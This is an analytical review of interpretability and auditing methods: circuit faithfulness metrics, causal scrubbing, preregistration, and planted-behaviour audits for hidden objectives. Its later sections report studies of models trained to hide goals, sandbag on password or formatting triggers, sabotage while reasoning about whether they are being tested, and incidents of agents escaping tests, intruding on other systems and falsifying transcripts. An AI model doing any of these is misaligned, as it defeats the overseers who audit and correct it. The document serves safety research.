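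The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with up to 30%. These results are strong evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary parts of the network. But a random circuit will often lack some essential connection, so a circuit can be more faithful than random ones even if it contains many edges it doesn't need. Half of the greater-than circuit's edges, for example, were dispensable.

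Removing a circuit should also do more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits passed this test when the random circuit's edges came from the rest of the network, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they could come from anywhere in the network. Strangely, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the whole network. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with those from a similar sentence, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

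### Testing what the parts compute

These tests check which parts of a network a task needs, but two researchers could agree on those parts and still disagree about what each one does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test claims about which parts matter and what they do together.

Suppose a network receives three numbers. A researcher claims that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of the two is. If she is right, she can swap A's activations between the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) without hurting the network's performance, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. She can also replace the third number with anything, because it shouldn't matter. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that the claim allows, at random and all at once, and measures how much of the network's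 performance remains.

The method showed how incomplete the standard account of induction was, at least in one two-layer language model. According to this account, a head in the lower layer marks each token with the identity of the one before it. When the model reaches the second "urs" in "Dursley", an induction head in the upper layer looks for a token marked "urs", finds "ley" and copies it. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports how much of the induction heads' contribution survived when researchers tested each part of the account:

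| Claim they tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| What the head copies depends only on the token it attends to | 90% |
| Tokens are marked only with the identity of the one before | 79% |
| What the head looks for depends only on the current token | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

Anyone who tested the three claims separately could have thought the account was largely right. When Redwood described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the standard account, their guesses about the result were roughly correct. They knew the account was a simplification, but readers could not have known from the usual diagram how much it left out.

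Redwood then revised the account four times. The final version lets the heads match up to three consecutive tokens and use information from more of the lower layer, and it recovered 86%, up from 35%. Part of this increase was to be expected, because a claim that more things matter permits fewer replacements, and a claim that everything matters would permit none and score 100%. Redwood also tested every version on the same pairs of texts. The rise is far too large to come from picking the best of five versions by luck, but Redwood would need new texts to find out how much of it would hold up on them.

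The scores are also hard to interpret. For a network that checks whether brackets balance, Redwood's most detailed explanation recovered 72% of performance. Yet the network's loss after scrubbing was 1.22, worse than the 0.57 it could have achieved by ignoring the brackets and always giving the same probability.

Redwood Research also lists false claims that the method can miss. The method can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, and it can overrate an account that leaves out components working against the answer, such as the heads that lower the right name's score. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later commented that the results for the indirect-object circuit were mediocre and that such findings had led the team to give up interpretability research within months. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on toy models, including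 one that adds numbers modulo a prime.

### One circuit, many scores

A circuit's score can change a lot depending on what researchers replace the removed parts with. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then recalculated the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit in several ways.

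The original 87% came from replacing whole heads with their average output, except at the positions in the sentence where the circuit uses them. Scores were lower when Miller and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs at every position, or used activations from another sentence instead of averages. Scores were much higher when they cut individual edges. Cutting edges at specific positions matches the claim about the circuit most closely, but it gave a median score well above 100%, which suggests that the parts outside the circuit normally push the model away from the right answer.

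Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's score gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, and calculating the percentages first gives their circuit a substantially higher score too.

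Scores also vary between prompts. For some groups of sentences, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. An average of 87% is therefore poor evidence that the circuit behaves like the model on any particular sentence.

To explain part of the disagreement, Miller and colleagues use a hard-coded network that computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One of its edges only gives a head each token's position, which is the same for every input. The edge seems essential when its activations are replaced with zeros, which destroys this information, but irrelevant when they are replaced with activations from another input, which preserves it. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automated searches missed part of the true circuit, but they had defined that circuit using zeros, while the searches used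 activations from other inputs or an approximation to this. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, and had all three searches consider edges, each search recovered the circuit perfectly.

The various scores can all be correct because they measure different things. Replacing a head's output with its average preserves the information that a name should come next, and tests how the model selects among names. Using zeros instead also tests how the model comes to predict a name. If a researcher reports a score of 87% without saying how the outputs were replaced, readers can't tell which of these tests the circuit passed.

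### Would another search find the same circuit?

Automated searches usually estimate each edge's importance on a set of prompts and keep the edges that score highest. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the result depends on the prompts and settings. Even when they calculated effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With a common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

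They then created 100 new datasets by drawing at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges found in both by the number found in either. This overlap averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three models. Two circuits of the same size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. Overlaps were about 0.8 when they used fresh datasets or reworded the prompts, though they didn't try rewording for one task.

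Changing the search settings could have much larger effects. In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, two searches for a greater-than circuit returned circuits of 28 and 10 edges, with only three in common. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. Two searches for an indirect-object circuit returned circuits that shared only one edge, but this is weaker evidence about whether good circuits are unique, because both circuits disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of prompts.

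Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. This would expose circuits that depend on a few lucky prompts. But a search with a consistent bias could return the same wrong circuit every time, so stability is better evidence against chance than against a mistaken method. The measure also treats all edges as equally important, so a circuit with a stable core could score lower because its minor edges keep changing.

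### Choosing the claim after seeing the data

Researchers usually find circuits by exploring, so they rarely know what they will claim before they look. This can weaken a test in several ways.

Researchers may choose a behaviour because it is convenient to study. Wang and colleagues picked the name task partly because a simple algorithm can solve it, so their success is weak evidence that other behaviours have equally tidy circuits. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model, they found that some of the attention heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to the names.

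Researchers may also try many candidate circuits and report only the best, which is as misleading as reporting only the largest of 144 ablation effects. If 20 circuits each truly reproduced 70% of a model's score gap, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 4 percentage points, the best would score about 77% on average but only about 70% on new prompts.

New prompts help only if they differ in the relevant way. The sentences for the indirect-object circuit came from 15 templates. Fresh sentences from those templates could expose a circuit that only works for certain names, but not one that only works for certain sentence structures.

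A claim found in the data can still be tested severely on new data. The prediction that repeating both names would confuse the model came from the circuit, but it was tested on new sentences and could have failed. Interpretability researchers can often generate thousands of new prompts in minutes, so they have less excuse for relying on old ones than researchers who have to recruit patients.

### Does preregistration make a test more severe?

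The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that preregistration matters because it lets readers judge how severe a test was. If they can see what the researchers planned to measure and what would have counted as failure, they can work out how easily a false claim could have passed. Planning a bad test in advance does not improve it. An unplanned test can be severe, but readers will find its severity harder to judge.

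Mark Rubin, a critic of this argument, accepts that preregistration can help readers assess severity in Mayo's sense, which depends on how often a procedure would mislead. He argues that it doesn't help with severity in Popper's sense, which depends on how a prediction follows from a theory and how surprising the prediction would be without that theory. Readers can assess that kind of severity regardless of when the researcher thought of the prediction. Rubin also argues that if researchers may depart from their plan, nobody knows the error rate of the procedure they followed, so readers can no longer tell from the plan how severe the test was.

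Rubin's point about Popper has some force when a claim makes a precise and surprising prediction. It has less for circuits that researchers find by searching, because a reader can't tell from a finished circuit how many others they tried. Mahale addresses this in a study of GPT-2 small by running all the alternatives. The preregistered plan listed 18,480 combinations of settings and the criteria for excluding any of them. Mahale also drafted two abstracts beforehand, one for each possible outcome.

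A fixed threshold can also stop researchers from overselling a small effect. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each of its analyses by how much was decided in advance. One analysis tested whether a model that runs its computation in repeated loops gets better at a new set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points, but the preregistered threshold was 8.25, so the paper lists the result as unclear rather than as an improvement.

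*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) preregistered a prediction about the geometry of features in Google's Gemma and found the reverse. The researchers are unlikely to have steered the analysis towards a result that contradicts their own prediction. They revised their plan once and published the revision with the rest of the record. But fixing an analysis in advance can't show that it measures the right thing.

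McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, shows more clearly how a threshold can fail to test anything. McCann trained a small network to track nested brackets and set four thresholds for a description of how it works:

| What the description has to match | Could it have failed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network's outputs | Yes | Missed the threshold by a factor of 1.74 |
| The network's weights | No, because McCann built it from those weights | Passed |
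| The effects of patching a component | No, after a change of method | Passed |
| The effects of removing a component | No, after a change of method | Passed |

McCann had planned to predict the effects of patching with a common approximation. The predictions needed a correlation of 0.99 with the measured effects, but in five networks the correlations were between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann then switched to a method whose predictions must equal the measured effects, apart from small numerical errors, so the threshold no longer tests the description. Rubin worries about this kind of departure from a plan. McCann reports only one deviation from the original plan, a change to the training procedure, although the plan had also specified the approximation and a different way of building the description.

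McCann explains which thresholds were certain to be met and tells readers not to treat those passes as evidence. McCann also used the description of one network to predict the effects in others trained from different starting points. These predictions could fail, and they did, with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69. The failures led McCann to propose that the networks store similar information in rotated coordinates, an idea McCann might never have considered under a looser standard.

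Researchers can download a public model and run an entire experiment before registering it, which is impossible in a drug trial that hasn't recruited anyone. A registration date is therefore weaker protection in interpretability than in medicine. It would help more if somebody else created the test prompts, or chose a new model, after the researchers published their claim.

### When AI agents propose and test the claims

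AI agents can now run this whole process. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that works on a circuit component by component. The agent observes a component, proposes a function for it, writes and runs an experiment, and decides whether the result supports the proposal. If not, the agent tries again, taking into account what it has ruled out.

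The agent was tested on 84 circuits whose workings were already known, so its answers could be checked. With the best of four language models, it chose the right one of five roles for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common role. Its written descriptions were less reliable, with a best average of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models usually began with reasonable ideas but failed later when they designed incomplete tests, wrote code that didn't run, or never settled on an answer. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Newer models have overtaken all four, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

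The design also has a weakness that better code would not fix, which is that the same agent proposes the claim, designs the test and judges the result, and stops when a claim passes. If each false claim had a 20% chance of passing its test, an agent that tried up to five false claims would accept one 67% of the time. Readers need to know how many claims the agent rejected before accepting one, and another agent should test the accepted claim on new inputs.

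A famous circuit is also a bad test of whether an agent can make discoveries. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit from memory, including its main groups of heads, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An agent could therefore report much of the right circuit without running a useful experiment. Khan and colleagues left two indirect-object tasks out of their benchmark for this reason.

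## What does it show when a search of the network finds nothing?

If an AI agent reports that an attention head copies names, other researchers can test that description on new text, but they have no description to test if the agent reports that it searched a model for a hidden objective and found none. The search is then the only evidence, and its value depends on which hidden objectives it could have found.

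When a search finds nothing, the severity of the claim "this model has no hidden objective" is the probability that the search would have found an objective if there were one, since that would have been the less favourable result. A quick walk through a house would probably reveal a piano but could easily miss a ring, so seeing neither is good evidence that there is no piano but poor evidence that there is no ring. If a search finds 40% of hidden objectives, finding nothing gives the claim a severity of 0.4, however long the search took.

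The probability that a search finds a hidden objective depends on what the objective affects. Suppose a search would find 95% of objectives that affect most of a model's answers, but only 5% of those that affect nothing except code for one company. If the search finds nothing, then by the worst-case rule that Mayo and Spanos use, the claim "no hidden objective" has a severity of 0.05, while the narrower claim "no hidden objective that affects most answers" has a severity of 0.95.

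Sometimes researchers know in advance that a search would miss something. For example, a search through an SAE's directions can't find a rare feature that the SAE never learned. More often they have to use positive controls to measure what a search misses. They hide something in a network, run the search and count how often it finds what they hid.

### Networks with known contents

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2. The researchers know what each part of the network does because they wrote the program. The paper compares working without such networks to designing a microscope lens with no familiar object to look at.

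However, compiled weights are unusually tidy. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover programs from their compiled weights. It reproduced the program exactly for more than 30% of the test networks, and more than 70% of its programs did the same job as the originals. But it had learned from thousands of examples of Tracr's output, so there is little reason to expect it to succeed on weights from ordinary training.

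*InterpBench* (2024) gets closer to ordinary networks by training 86 small transformers to follow circuits that the researchers chose. It argues that a method that can't find the right circuit in these transformers won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models either. That is a good reason to distrust methods that fail on the small transformers, but succeeding on them doesn't show that a method will work on the advanced models. *Tracr* concedes that nobody is likely to compile a full language model, so researchers who want to hide an objective in one have to put it there by training.

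### One hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained a model on invented documents about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have strange biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to conceal its objective, which was to get high scores from reward models even when users would not like the answers.

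Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. SAEs helped, because some of the active directions pointed to the objective. But the comparison can't show how much they contributed, because every team that could examine the weights could also search the training data.

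Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the same game. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may be unrepresentative.

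All of these runs concern one objective in one model. A thousand more would give a precise estimate of how often the agents find that objective, but almost no information about how often they would find a different one.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in four ways, combining two methods of teaching the behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it. The model learned the behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it. It was then trained to copy answers that gave nothing away, and in the stronger version it was also penalised for confessing.

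An AI investigator examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of text for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches of prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
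| Chat, plus batches of answers that the model has to finish | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering is the only one of these methods that uses the model's internals. It made the results worse because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

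Other tools that use internals did better, but only on some models. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The model in the game with four teams had also learned from documents, which may be one reason interpretability tools were so useful there.

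A gain from these tools can also be misleading. *Pando* (2026) points out that if the right questions would get a model to reveal its behaviour, a tool may seem to read that behaviour from the internals when it has only helped the auditor ask better questions. When the models' explanations of their own behaviour were faithful in that study, prompting did at least as well as every method that used internals.

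Sometimes a search finds nothing because the investigator missed evidence that the tool had found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) picked out directions related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. So a positive control has to test the whole search, including the person or agent who interprets the tool's output.

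Even 58% probably overstates how severely such a search would test a claim that a behaviour is absent. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the investigator always had to make ten guesses, so it could never report finding nothing. In a real audit, somebody would have to decide which of the ten guesses to believe.

### False alarms

To find out how often a search raises false alarms, researchers also need models with nothing to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included some in an experiment led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged:

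- Cedar imitated a weaker model on many tasks unless the prompt began with a password.
- Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the descriptions of its tools used four-space indentation instead of two.

The other three models did not sandbag, but the team had given two of them habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

A second team had 160 person-hours to find the two sandbaggers, Oak and Cedar, using prompts, transcripts and probes for deception. It flagged Oak and all three benign models but missed Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In a further 80 hours, when it could also train the models, it caught Cedar but lowered its suspicion of Oak too far and missed it.

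The probes would have led to somewhat better predictions in the first round, but the team didn't rely on them much, partly because the distracting habits also triggered them. Training worked better, since one correct example of a task was enough to bring out the sandbaggers' full ability on it. But this sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

The experiment had only two sandbagging models and one team of auditors, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. It does show that auditors can search a model carefully and still wrongly conclude that it isn't sandbagging.

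### What can ten successes show?

Suppose a search misses each planted case with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten cases, a search with a 26% miss rate would still find all ten about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

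*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Planted cases, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the search succeeds in all ten test cases, the claim that its miss rate is below 26% has a severity of 0.95, but the claim that it is below 5% has a severity of 0.40. Raising the severity of the 5% claim to 0.95 takes 59 cases with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

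Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a version of the behavioural audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign ones. A human auditor who reviewed an automated tester's output correctly identified all five within two hours. But because the test included so few models, by the formula the audit could still miss up to 63% of such saboteurs and wrongly flag up to 78% of harmless models. The automated tester on its own caught only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries lost the incriminating examples among thousands of transcripts.

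Another of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours. It missed 30%, but with so few cases its true miss rate could be as high as 61%.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. *AuditBench* has 56 models, close to the 59 needed for the 5% limit, but they contain only 14 behaviours, all planted in the same original model. If a search always found or missed all four versions of a behaviour together, the 56 models would count as only 14 cases. Even if the search missed none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would then be 19%.

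The probability that a model which passed the search has a hidden objective depends on how common such objectives are, not only on the search's miss rate. If one model in ten had a hidden objective and the search missed 26% of those models without raising any false alarms, about 3% of the models that passed would have one. Nobody knows the true share, so we can't calculate this probability for a real model.

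A miss rate measured on one version of a tool also may not hold for the next. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. All its scores improved early in training, but further training could lower some of its scores on auditing tasks. Developers who update such a tool therefore have to repeat the controls.

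### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

A miss rate for planted behaviours applies to natural ones only if a search finds both equally well. Planted behaviours are probably easier to find, partly because researchers usually plant them by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Julian Minder and colleagues found that this training changes only a small part of what the model represents, and that the change is easy to interpret. They took the average difference in activations between the trained model and the original, then added more of that difference to the trained model's activations while it wrote about something else. The resulting text often revealed what the training had been about.

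Planting a hidden behaviour can also leave accidental clues. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models, after finishing an answer, went on to write the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the stronger training against confessing. They traced it to a mistake in the training data, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they had missed the mistake, an auditor could have recognised a tampered model without learning anything about its hidden behaviour.

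Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the method of planting a fault matters. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a fault they want to study. They used three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted these in two models of about a billion parameters each, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

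They then searched with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk built into the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
| Learning from the answers of a model that already had the quirk | 16.3% |
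| The same, where that model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

If the oracle finds nothing, the claim that the model has no such quirk has therefore passed a test with a severity of about 0.41 or 0.06, depending on how the model would have acquired the quirk. Building the quirk into the original training is probably the closest of these methods to how an unwanted behaviour would arise in practice, and it usually made the quirk harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that quirks planted in the ordinary way are easy to detect partly because the training examples are written in an unnatural style. A model that learns from another model's answers doesn't pick up that style.

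Most of the tools worked best when the researchers could compare the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which developers often don't have for their most advanced models. But the experiment used small models and harmless quirks, so the exact rates may not apply to a large model with a dangerous objective.

*AuditBench* shows a similar dependence on training in a much larger model. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. A benchmark with only the easier kind of model would have overstated how well the tools work.

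Whether a search finds anything also depends on the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions. Three tools that use internals all helped an auditing agent find racial bias, but one of them, steering, lowered the agent's success with age bias by 0.21. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often the agent found it without access to internals (correlation 0.79). A natural bias that a model never mentions would presumably be harder to find.

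Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. The first team in Taylor and colleagues' study chose its models to defeat the auditors, whereas a behaviour that arose by accident in training would not be selected that way. The team also trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models didn't have to plan it in their written reasoning, where an auditor might have read it. A model that worked out for itself when to sandbag might reveal that it was doing so, or it might adapt to the auditors and be harder to catch.

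### When the model recognises a test

A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass any number of behavioural audits. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained came close to doing this. In a simulated emergency, a supposed manager ordered it to release another model without permission. It refused, but its reasoning included its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, the question of whether the situation was real or a test, and the point that refusing might give it more freedom to do damage later. The auditors caught it because they could read this reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train any of their saboteurs to hide their aims or to behave differently in tests, and they list both as future work.

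A search that reads a network's activations can still miss a behaviour that the test inputs don't trigger, because activations, unlike weights, depend on the input. Several of the tools in *AuditBench* read activations from 50 general questions, which may never trigger a behaviour that depends on the situation. One model with a planted behaviour gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally, and none of the tools that use internals helped the investigator find this. Making the model write the user's messages did help, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

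### What happens with natural cases?

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for a test case that nobody had built for the purpose. Chinese developers train their models to censor some political topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must contain at least some of the facts. Casademunt and colleagues tried to recover such facts with 90 questions.

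Some methods that had worked on planted cases failed here. Making the model write the user's messages had been one of the most successful methods in *AuditBench*, but here it produced less honest answers than ordinary chat did. SAEs did not clearly help, because most of their directions responded only to particular words.

Probes for deception did transfer to censored topics, although the researchers had trained them only on pairs of prompts that asked for accurate or inaccurate information about other subjects. On one Qwen3 model, the probes detected false answers almost as well as the model did when asked to judge its own answers, but on the other they did worse. This is good evidence that a probe can work on a kind of falsehood it wasn't trained on. It is weaker evidence about hidden objectives, because the developers had deliberately trained the censorship in and the researchers already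 knew which topics to ask about.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted or known about beforehand. AI agents then predicted how changes to a prompt would affect each behaviour. In a summary of the study, Anthropic reports that agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. According to the study, it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

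Defenders of planted cases can reply that natural ones have a worse problem. Natural cases alone can't give a miss rate, because researchers can't count the behaviours that every search missed. Anthropic accepts that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, but values them because the researchers know what there is to find.

Researchers can also improve the controls. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that, since nobody knows which kind of training will produce models most like future ones, researchers should test their tools on many kinds. Szablewski and colleagues recommend matching how strongly the models show each behaviour, and including models that learned the behaviour from another model, because these are difficult cases that take little effort to produce. With enough variety, one lucky choice of training method could no longer make a poor search look good.

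These are good reasons to keep using planted cases, and a search that misses most of the easy ones gives little support to a claim of absence. But a low miss rate on planted objectives applies to natural ones only if the natural ones are no harder to find, and planting more cases of the same kind can't test that assumption. Building a quirk into a model's original training often made it harder to find, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Szablewski and colleagues expect that quirks acquired even earlier in training would be harder still to find, but they haven't tested this.

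## How severe must a test be before a safety decision rests on it?

Nobody knows how often a search for hidden objectives misses ones that arise naturally. Developers still use evidence about internals to decide whether to release a model, to investigate misbehaviour and to choose which conversations to review. Whether the evidence is good enough depends on what else supports the decision and how serious a mistake would be.

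### How developers use the evidence

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model behaved well but often remarked that it was probably being tested, which may have been why it behaved well. Researchers found directions in its activations that seemed to represent test-like situations. When they suppressed these directions, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. If its good behaviour had depended entirely on recognising the test, suppressing that recognition should have made it behave much worse. The modest change is therefore evidence that the good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test, but only if the researchers suppressed most of the recognition.

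Anthropic also examined activations when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of the model. One copy writes a description of a list of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. During the audit, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test without saying so.

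The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could contain a false detail and still help the second copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other interpretability techniques and with altered prompts, and they present the findings as case studies. In this audit, researchers used the descriptions to decide where to look and didn't rely on them alone for the conclusion.

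Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misaligned aims that affect their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. The argument rests on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way these particular models were trained, and their alignment assessment. The descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations were part of such an assessment. Anthropic judges that two of these four reasons make such aims "unlikely" and that the other two make them only "somewhat unlikely". Concluding "very unlikely" therefore requires the four reasons to be at least partly independent.

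Investigators have also used evidence about internals to study misconduct. In a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has put considerable effort into them.

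A claim in a safety investigation can rest entirely on transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set that contained the fourth case. A second scan, of about 481 million, found all four and nothing else as serious. The four known cases were a useful positive control, but with so few, the scan could still miss up to 53% of such incidents. All four also came from evaluations built by one partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the scan finds incidents elsewhere.

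Investigators of another incident apparently had no evidence about internals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had looked into falsifying their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. This is a good reason to want a second source of evidence, although it doesn't show that reading the activations would have worked.

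The third use is monitoring. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text. His team wants such monitors partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a reader of its transcripts has less to find. But he says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

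### Monitors and mechanisms

A company might claim that its monitor flags 95% of requests for help with cyber-attacks. It might also claim that its model won't sabotage the company because the model has no aim that would lead it to do so. Both claims may be based on the same activations, but they need different evidence.

The claim about the monitor concerns a rate, which researchers can estimate by running the monitor on fresh examples, without knowing why it works. Sharkey and colleagues list among the limitations of probes that they detect correlations rather than causes. This is a serious objection to saying that a probe has found the network's representation of harmful intent, but it matters much less for a monitor, as long as the correlation holds in the conversations where the monitor will be used.

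The claim about sabotage is supposed to cover situations nobody has sampled, including ones where the model has far more power than in any test. A measured rate can't cover those, so the company is relying on a mechanism. If it has misunderstood that mechanism, it has no reason to expect the claim to hold in a new situation.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports detection and false-positive rates for a monitor that doesn't read activations. Claude assesses each conversation for misuse immediately after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

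These figures measure the monitor's agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both miss doesn't count as a miss. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor with these rates would raise about 13 false alarms for every real case. A company could use it to choose conversations for human review, the use Zhang and colleagues describe for its priority scores, but it would be a terrible basis for closing accounts automatically.

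*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that use activation probes to detect attempts to misuse Google's models for cyber-attacks. Existing probe designs worked on short inputs but generalised poorly to long ones, so the researchers developed new designs and trained them on more varied data. They also found that combining a probe with a slower language-model classifier gave high accuracy while using little compute. The poor generalisation to long inputs shows that an error rate can be accurate for the test data but wrong for the product, even when nobody has misinterpreted a mechanism.

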